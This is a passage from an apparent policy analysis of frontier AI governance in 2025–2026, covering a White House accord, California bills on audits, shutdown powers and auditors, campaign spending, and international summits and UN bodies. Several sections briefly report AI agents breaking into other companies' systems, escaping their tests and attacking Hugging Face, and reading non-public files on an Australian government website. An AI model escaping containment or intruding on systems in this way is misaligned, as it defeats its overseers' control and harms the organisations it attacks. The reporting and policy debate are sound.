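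Congress could give some of these outsiders a legal right of access to developers' work by passing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Evaluators would benefit most, because a company could no longer shut them out after an awkward result. Employees might gain someone outside the company to talk to, and business users and the public would benefit if the evaluators could publish. A right of access would not by itself give any of these groups a say in what the standards should be.

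### The case for a small voluntary agreement

The administration argues that the United States is in a race with China and must not adopt rules that slow it down. At the lunch, Trump wanted companies to police themselves. Austin quotes an FTC official as later saying that "we need to win this SI race absolutely". Amodei, who had called for slower development, said that the country could "win safely" if the companies cooperated with Trump and with one another, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

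Speed is the best argument for the agreement. Zuckerberg took his idea from the dinner to a signed text in about a week, while the EU Code took almost a year to write. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken into other companies' systems, and Congress had passed nothing. Even a weak promise to monitor models has some value if it takes effect before the next incident. But much of the speed came from putting off the hard questions. Adding dates took another nine weeks, and the companies still had to write the minimum standards.

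A small group could also reach an agreement that a larger one might not have. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and xAI signed only one chapter of it, yet both have now accepted outside audits in principle. That is a real gain over SAFA, whose founders include neither company. Microsoft and Amazon were present but did not join the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" that the whole industry could come to. He drafted the text to be acceptable to his competitors, so it reflects the least that all six companies would accept, which may be well below what most of them already do.

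The argument about China is a better reason to make rules quickly than to make them without outside comment. The accord set no deadline before the end of the year, so the administration could have spent two weeks in October reading written comments from universities, business users and civil rights groups without delaying any model. It could still do this for the minimum standards due in January, and also invite comments from Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers such as Cohere.

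Governments can learn from a voluntary trial what to put into law. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". To do that well, legislators need to know what the auditors found, how much the audits cost and which controls failed. At present only the six companies' boards of directors have that information, so when Congress next considers a bill, it will have to ask the companies how well their own accord has worked.

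## California: open legislation, lobbying and campaign money

California's legislature has been writing frontier AI rules in public since 2024. The state publishes every version of a bill. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis that lists supporters and opponents and often quotes the changes they want. An outside group that proposes a bill goes on record as its sponsor. Readers can compare a provision before and after an interest group objected to it, which outsiders could not do for the White House accord. But the public record shows little about private meetings between lobbyists and legislators, and a trade association can sign a letter without showing which of its members wanted it.

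California's rules matter well beyond the state. The California governor's office (2025) says 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, considers California and the federal government the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a frontier model, be able to shut the model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group.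 Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. Mozilla feared that it would hurt open-source developers, and OpenAI warned that it could slow the industry's growth. techyes' *California ai regulation news stories* lists both as critics, along with Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who represented San Francisco.

Before the final votes, Wiener removed a strong enforcement power from the bill at Anthropic's request. An earlier version let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before anyone had come to harm. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could sue only once a model had caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This was an ordinary compromise in which a named company made its request openly, Wiener accepted part of it, and the bill kept developers'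 main duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered large models regardless of how risky they were. A California governor has to explain a veto but does not have to disclose who argued for it. The public record contains much less evidence about what caused the veto than about what caused Wiener's amendment, even though the veto mattered far more. Newsom's stated reason was serious, though, and the experts he consulted afterwards agreed that size alone was a poor test.

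### The working group and SB 53

Newsom chose three academics to lead a working group on what should replace SB 1047: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and the investment firm a16z, which also opposed the bill, had invested in her AI company. Someone worried about industry capture would have had reason to expect a report that favored the industry.

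The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft listed measures for lawmakers to consider, including disclosure of risks, independent evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for telling the government about harmful models. Commenters could not force the group to respond, but the final version kept independent evaluation and did not move towards the industry's position on it. The group argued that developers do not always volunteer information about their data, security and testing (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). It also cited a complaint by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, about limited access in a 2024 evaluation.

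Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned much of the report into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties against developers that do not comply. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Anthropic endorsed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed it.

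The legislature removed an audit requirement from SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any material it reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results. Committee staff wrote in September that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that nobody now verifies whether companies keep their commitments. It added that SB 53 does not require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market to reduce that risk.

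This amendment comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than the change to SB 1047. The working group had recently defined the public interest, the text moved away from that definition, and the legislature's staff linked the bill's amendments to its opponents. Bills on bias in health care AI, on companion chatbots, and on chatbots for children also lost audit requirements that earlier versions had contained. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) found that California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI, despite numerous attempts.

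The committee explained that the state had no rules on who could audit, what standards auditors should apply, or how to keep them independent. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had called the auditing profession "virtually non-existent", though they did so in a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill meant to regulate auditors. Their argument had some force, since a bad audit can give a dangerous model a good reputation.

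On this evidence, the industry influenced the result, but dropping the audit still looks more like compromise than capture, or at worst like weak capture. The industry's objection was reasonable, the bill needed the signature of a governor who had rejected its predecessor, and the public was better off with SB 53 than with nothing. The objection will be less convincing if the state sets up a working system for auditors and legislators still drop the audits.

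### SB 813: a commission becomes a set of working groups

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 were meant to set up that system together. Under the June 2026 version of SB 813, a seven-member commission would have written safety standards for auditors to apply. Two members would have come from businesses, one large and one small. The other five would have been an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

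Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill. Its supporters included Children Now, Oakland Privacy, the state's Little Hoover Commission and Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms and stood to gain customers, also supported it. TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association opposed the bill, and the Chamber opposed it unless it was amended. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes and that companies could face conflicting definitions of good practice. The July analysis lists no position registered by a frontier developer under its own name.

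Encode supported the bill but worried that the governor would appoint too many commissioners. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee each appoint one. The Chamber objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Committee staff suggested adding staff or working groups to address this.

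The final text drops the commission that would have set the standards, on which civil society and labour organisations would have had guaranteed seats. Under the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency sets the criteria and convenes working groups. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency consults civil society and labour organisations only "as appropriate".

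The Senate first passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026), and accepted the final version by 37 to 0 on 30 August. Some opponents may have changed their minds because of the amendments, and others because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The commission was dropped after the Chamber criticised it, but the legislature may have wanted to save money or avoid creating a new body. The Chamber also did not get its preferred outcome, which was to leave standards to established standards organisations. Without evidence that the Chamber caused the change, this also counts as a compromise, though workers and civil society lost out.

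The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which, like the federal rules, requires agencies to respond to comments. AB 1405 refers to that procedure for the agency's regulations on auditors, but SB 813 does not mention it. Under SB 813, civil society groups may therefore find it harder to demand reasons if the agency ignores their comments.

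### Who may check a developer, and who pays

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 (reproduced by CalMatters, 2026) covers auditors, who check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. SB 813 creates a more select category, the independent verification organisation, which must convince the state that it can assess a model's risks.

| | Registered auditor, AB 1405 | Independent verification organisation, SB 813 |
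|---|---|---|
| How to qualify | Register, pay a fee, and disclose methods and credentials | Apply to the agency and demonstrate expertise |
| Deadline for the state | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Payment by the company | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not dependent on the findings |
| Limits on other ties | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of its own work | No operational or management dependence; free from the company's control |
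| Penalty | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | Suspension or loss of the designation |

Registration alone is weak evidence of an auditor's competence. Auditors describe their own procedures, and the registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement. From 2029, however, auditors must register to sell audits covered by the law, and anyone can report their misconduct to the state.

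The rules on auditors changing jobs became looser as AB 1405 moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could start negotiating with the company as soon as the audit ends. The change may be due to California's employment law rather than lobbying. The state protects workers' freedom to change employers unusually strongly, and the earlier bill had to override that protection explicitly. A 12-month ban still applies in the other direction, to people who recently worked for the company on the matter under audit.

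Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own code, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The code gives California a tested set of rules to start from, but the public relies on a board that has regulated financial accounts but has no comparable record on AI.

Under both laws, as under the White House accord, the developer chooses its evaluator. A ban on paying for a particular result does not stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of another contract, and neither law caps the share of an evaluator's income from one company. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

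SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, although the governor's working group had made independent evaluation one of its main recommendations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company that undergoes an audit can use it as evidence in a lawsuit, but a court need not treat it as conclusive. The Illinois legislature had gone further in May 2026 by passing a bill that required annual audits of large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported that bill.

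### The November 2026 proposals

Two months after signing the bills, Newsom proposed making independent evaluation compulsory. In September he had ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and to recommend new ones. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four of the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

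The proposals would restore two protections that SB 53 lost during the amendments of 2025 and tighten a third.

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | SB 53 as passed | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit, with results sent to the attorney general | None | Continuing checks by licensed verifiers, which give the state unredacted findings |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees | Contractors and former employees added |
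| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report within 48 hours |

Evaluators would follow a model through training, development and release, and would need enough access to do so. The report also asks legislators to consider letting state officials assign the evaluators, an idea close to Anthropic's proposal for random assignment. A surcharge on evaluators' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster where universities could do their own safety research. Other proposals would let the state limit companies' use of AI to design more AI.

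SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Industry opposition had helped make such ideas controversial at the time. In 2026, after AI agents had attacked real organisations, the same governor proposed letting state officials order a shutdown themselves if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed.

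Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through and that the Speaker of the Assembly calls AI safety a top priority. Wiblin wants the public and AI company staff to press for the plan, and he expects the courts to be the main threat to it. The formal list of supporters and opponents will start only when a committee takes up a bill.

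The timetable could cut that stage short. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that by 26 November Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed within 30 days, before he left office. The legislature was due back on 7 December. In a regular session, California's constitution bars committees from hearing a new bill for 30 days, unless three-quarters of the chamber vote to waive the delay. Supporters argue that the danger is too close for a long debate, but waiving the delay would leave small organisations very little time to find mistakes or ask to take part.

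### What the super PACs bought

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one opposed to strict AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) uses federal filings to track campaign money up to mid-October 2026.

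| Committee | Position | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against strict regulation | $28.4 million spent; more than $20 million left; no new donations to the main committee in the last quarter |
| Guardrails Alliance | For safety rules | $1.65 million in new donations; $1.2 million spent against candidates Leading the Future supported |
| Tomorrow Together | For safety rules | $4 million in spending announced |
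| Public First, backed by Anthropic | For safety rules | A further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener |

Leading the Future's spending and remaining funds together came to about half of the sum it launched with. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving anything. Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition is willing to outspend its rival, but their figures for the safety committees are partial and cannot show which side spent more. They acknowledge that their publication, Transformer, may have helped set off the protests at OpenAI.

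Leading the Future's largest reported campaign was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for the US House. The group spent $8.2 million opposing him, more than a quarter of its total, and he lost the Democratic primary. The spending may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

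These sums went to federal races, so they are weak evidence of why California's legislators voted as they did. Meta set up a separate committee in 2025 for the state's own elections. The November results favoured regulation in California. Voters elected Becerra, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Nothing in the state's record since 2025 suggests that money stopped new rules. SB 813 became law with no Senate votes against its final version. But campaign money can also work as a threat, and campaign filings would not show that a legislator dropped an audit requirement to avoid a well-funded opponent.

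Supporters of a pluralist reading can point to real competition. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides, so no single company could claim to speak for the industry. OpenAI's employees, who had no formal role in the campaign, cost one side $25 million. The safety committees have also funded a popular cause, since about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing even before the attacks of 2026.

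Critics can reply that most of the money on both sides comes from people who make their living from AI. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have also funded the safety side. Anthropic may sincerely want safety rules and still prefer the ones it already meets.

Donors do compete over whether to regulate frontier AI, but much less over what the rules should contain. Those who disagree about shutdown powers may agree that workers do not need a seat on a standards commission. Oakland Privacy could register its support for SB 813 by letter, but it could not put $8.2 million into a House race.

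## The AI summits and the United Nations: invitation by hosts, decision by governments

In California, anyone can read a bill and write to the committee that will hear it, but outsiders have no such right at international meetings on frontier AI. The host government chose the guests at each of the four AI summits held since 2023. At the United Nations (UN), the member states decide, and scientists, companies and campaign groups need their permission to speak.

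The host of an AI summit can move fast and leave out anyone likely to cause trouble. The UN gives each of its 193 member states a seat, including those left out of other AI talks. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 finding that seven countries, all of them developed, took part in every major international effort to govern AI, while 118 countries took part in none.

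| Summit | Guests | Who signed the main text | The US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Roughly 150 people, all invited | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders online, ministers in person, with executives and some academics and campaign groups | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | The US signed both, China neither |
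| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people | About 60 countries and international bodies | China signed, the US did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Open to the general public, apart from some sessions | More than 90 countries by April 2026 | Both signed |

None of these texts is binding. The promises did not become stricter as the number of signatories grew, and the most specific ones came from smaller groups that met alongside the main event.

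### Bletchley Park: two days and two guest lists

The British government focused the first summit on the dangers of frontier models. The guest list included about 40 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and xAI, and a similar number of universities, research institutes and civil society organisations. The civil society organisations included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all study harms that AI already causes.

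Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, publicly urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation for national security reasons. Sunak answered that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of technology, who called for AI to stay under human control and said that every country had a right to use it, as Courthouse News reported. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also on the list.

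Sunak responded to his critics partly through the summit's schedule. Ministers had said beforehand that some sessions would be only for like-minded countries. On the first day, China joined the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement that, according to Computer Weekly, covered subjects from human rights and bias to deliberate misuse and loss of control. On the second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with a group of leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of this agreement, which was more practical than the declaration.

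More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals outside the summit also objected, in an open letter to Sunak coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. They complained that the summit was a closed event dominated by large technology companies and that it had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI. The guest list included no trade union, which supports their complaint about workers. It gives less support to the idea that critics of the industry were absent.

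The host's choice of subject probably mattered more than its choice of guests. It settled the topic before sending out invitations, so a guest who cared about welfare algorithms had little chance to change it. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, defended the focus by saying that nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh replied in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that well-funded groups were doing exactly that, while people wrongly refused welfare payments or credit by algorithms had few ways to be heard. He argued that the summit gave attention, and therefore power, to organisations that already had plenty of both. He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main funds for European civil society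 groups spent on AI advocacy. The comparison is lopsided, because the first sum covers the whole industry and every subject it lobbies on, while the second covers a single fund.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Its most important outcome was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI signed later, bringing the total to 20.

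Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By METR's count, 12 companies had published such a policy by March 2025. The signatories chose their own thresholds, and no government undertook to penalise companies that missed the deadline.

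The signatories were a much broader group than the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all American. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, made a promise about dangerous models even though their government signed neither of the summit's two official texts. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most prominent developers, did not sign. Cohere and Mistral, which are not members of the Forum, signed on the same terms as OpenAI, because two governments had gathered the signatories and larger competitors had no control over the list.

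The ten countries and the EU that adopted the leaders' declaration also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led to a network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. To join, a country needs an official body that can do technical work on AI, or at least a plan for one, and few governments have either. The members run joint tests of models. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is probably the summits' most useful legacy for governments that would otherwise have to believe what companies tell them, but it offers nothing to countries that have no testers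 to take part.

### Attendance and agenda in Paris and New Delhi

France opened the third summit to many more people and subjects. According to the Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*, guests from over 30 countries were expected, including US Vice President JD Vance and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The final statement refers to participants from more than 100 countries. Safety became one of several themes, alongside jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. China and India signed the statement. The United States, which had signed at earlier summits and is home to most frontier developers, refused. Britain also refused, saying the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

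The New Delhi summit regained that signature. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of who had influence there. It is a review for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues write as participants, having helped to run a side event at the summit for more than 400 experts, and they give the hosts considerable credit. The Indian government set up working groups and published their results, accredited events that outside groups had organised beforehand, and put civil society sessions on the official programme. It was also the first summit held in the Global Majority, the review's term for countries outside the rich world, and researchers and campaigners from those countries found it easier to take part.

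Academics and civil society groups had much less influence over what the summit decided. Hickok and colleagues found little connection between these groups' discussions and the decisions governments made on the main agenda. The hosts set the terms of inclusion without negotiating them. Civil society representatives could not attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were in the building. The picture people remember from the summit shows Modi hand in hand with an all-male row of mostly American technology executives.

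The review calls this a "participation paradox," in which governments invite civil society groups to speak on more and more panels, but the agenda is complete before they arrive. The Paris summit had a similar problem. France created a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, but the results were uneven and France restricted access to the main summit.

The New Delhi declaration includes ideas that both civil society groups and the Indian government wanted, such as wider access to computing power and support for local innovation, so their inclusion does not show that the groups influenced the text. Showing influence would require a proposal that the hosts had first resisted, and the review does not trace any proposal from a working group to the final text. The groups did poorly on subjects where governments were reluctant. The declaration has no way to track whether anyone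 keeps its voluntary promises, and it falls short on human rights. A text with fewer demands is easier for rivals to sign, and both the United States and China could accept this one.

### What is settled about Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It was confirmed as host only during the New Delhi meeting. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host the 2027 summit and host the 2028 one, but as of April 2026 nobody had confirmed this.

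Very little else about participation was settled at that point. The summits have no secretariat, no common rules and no agreed way of choosing hosts, so India's working groups and accredited events do not carry over to Switzerland, and a group that earned a place in New Delhi has to start again with a new government. This is hardest on small organisations, which cannot raise money or plan travel for a meeting without knowing its subject and entry conditions. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer people from poorer countries will come to Geneva unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to bring them. They want hosts to adopt methods from older internet governance meetings, with a standard procedure for outside contributions and sessions in which officials, companies and campaigners deliberate together. Switzerland could do much of this alone by publishing its invitation criteria and a draft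 agenda early enough for people to comment on them.

### How the UN picks its scientists

The UN set out its rules in resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted in August 2025. The resolution created two permanent bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits. It replaced a looser advisory body. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, Secretary-General António Guterres created that body in 2023 for one year, and its 39 members included company executives, officials and academics.

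The new panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. They went through four stages:

1. The UN put out an open call, and more than 2,600 people came forward.
2. Guterres drew up a list of 40, for which he had to weigh expertise, region and gender. No more than two could have the same nationality or the same affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible.
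3. The General Assembly voted on the list in February 2026 and approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against.
4. The panel elected two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. They are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The limit on nationality is the strictest part. At most two of the 40 members can be American, although the United States has most of the frontier developers and a large share of the scientists who study their models. The limit keeps any one country from dominating the panel, but it also means the panel loses some first-hand knowledge.

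The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but the resolution does not say what happens after they do, and it does not bar people who work for AI companies. A strict ban would have excluded many of the most knowledgeable people. Without one, the public relies on members to disclose fully and on the co-chairs to keep a conflicted member away from the relevant chapter. Company staff can also contribute from outside the panel. In September 2026 Guterres invited experts at frontier laboratories and safety institutes to take part in its work, as the Egyptian outlet El Balad reported.

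Governments seem less likely to capture the panel than they would if ministries nominated its members, because a state that dislikes one scientist has to reject the whole list or persuade the Secretary-General to change it. Such persuasion would be private and hard to detect. The panel has already published a brief unwelcome to a powerful company. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel issued it just as the Assembly opened in September, and that it covered how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their tests and hacked Hugging Face. The brief came only about two months after the attack.

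### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. At many UN meetings, an organisation without standing accreditation can attend only if no member state objects, and a state can object without giving a reason. The resolution sets broader terms for the Dialogue, which it describes as a platform for governments "and all relevant stakeholders", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Someone must still decide which stakeholders are relevant.

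Outsiders could send written contributions beforehand. Speakers counted more than 150, according to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* by the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious network that had sent one itself. That total is modest for a worldwide process, and well under half of what the EU received when it consulted on its Code. In the United Nations programme, up to two thematic discussions ran at a time, each with two chairs, one from a member state and one from outside government.

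The Dialogue exists to exchange experience and discuss cooperation, and it cannot adopt a safety rule. A non-governmental co-chair therefore shares control only of the discussion. Sharing the chair would rank high on Arnstein's ladder if the meeting could make decisions. The Dialogue may prove valuable later, if governments take up an idea they first heard there. Its second meeting, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to turn high-level ideas into practical ones.

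### Who briefed the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, held a briefing on frontier AI. France called the meeting as that month's president. The Council can invite anyone it thinks competent to inform it, and in practice the president has a large say in whom it invites.

| Council meeting on AI | Presidency | Briefers from outside the UN staff |
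|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio; the computer scientist Yejin Choi |
| September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

In 2024, Kariuki thanked LeCun and Li on Britain's behalf in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists the speakers at the 2025 debate. Company representatives had briefed the Council before, but had never made up a majority of the briefers.

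Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the four briefers of 2026 asked for overlapping things. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. He also called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Altman proposed common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then building systems for states to check one another's commitments.

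Delangue disagreed with the other two executives. OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, and he argued that developers should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors. He suggested requiring developers to share the full record of what their agents do. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, with a few companies and countries having more than the rest. He also told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

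Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that the Council should share good practice and stay out of global regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, both wanted more than companies could provide alone, and Barrot asked for an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

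A former OECD chief of staff sharply criticized the guest list in an essay for IPS Journal. Apart from the member states' representatives, no women spoke, nor did anyone from the Global South or civil society. Bengio was the only briefer from outside industry. The essay points out that the French could have partly corrected this by also inviting Bengio's co-chair, Ressa. Women had briefed the Council in 2024 and 2025, so they were available.

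The same essay complains that the meeting ignored jobs, inequality and mental health. The guest list is less to blame for this than the Council's mandate, which covers peace and security. Several members warned the Council against straying into the work of other UN bodies. A European diplomat also cited the mandate when defending the meeting to The Straits Times, saying that it aimed to show how a loss of control over AI could threaten states and that such questions "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate".

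Miliband gave the best defence of the speakers. According to Al Bayan, he argued that technology leaders were telling governments plainly that preventing a catastrophe could not be left to technology leaders, and that governments had to listen because they were right. Testimony against one's own interest deserves some weight, but Altman and Amodei both described the kind of testing standards that their companies already know how to meet. A union official or an independent auditor might have asked who would write those standards and who would pay for the tests.

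None of this amounts to capture, because the Council adopted no rule that the companies could have skewed in their favour. It is closer to the agenda-setting that worried Wei and colleagues' interviewees, though Delangue used his time to criticise closed laboratories, which counts against even that charge.

The choice of format also kept governments out. Normally only the 15 Council members respond at a briefing, whereas any UN member can ask to speak at an open debate, which the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records as the format of the 2025 meeting. While the Council met, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was telling reporters elsewhere in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. Australia had been harmed by the kind of incident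 the Council was discussing, but it was not a Council member. The Democratic Republic of the Congo does have an elected seat, and The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objecting at the meeting that developing countries should not merely receive standards "that they did not adequately participate in shaping".

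### The Finnish and Norwegian call

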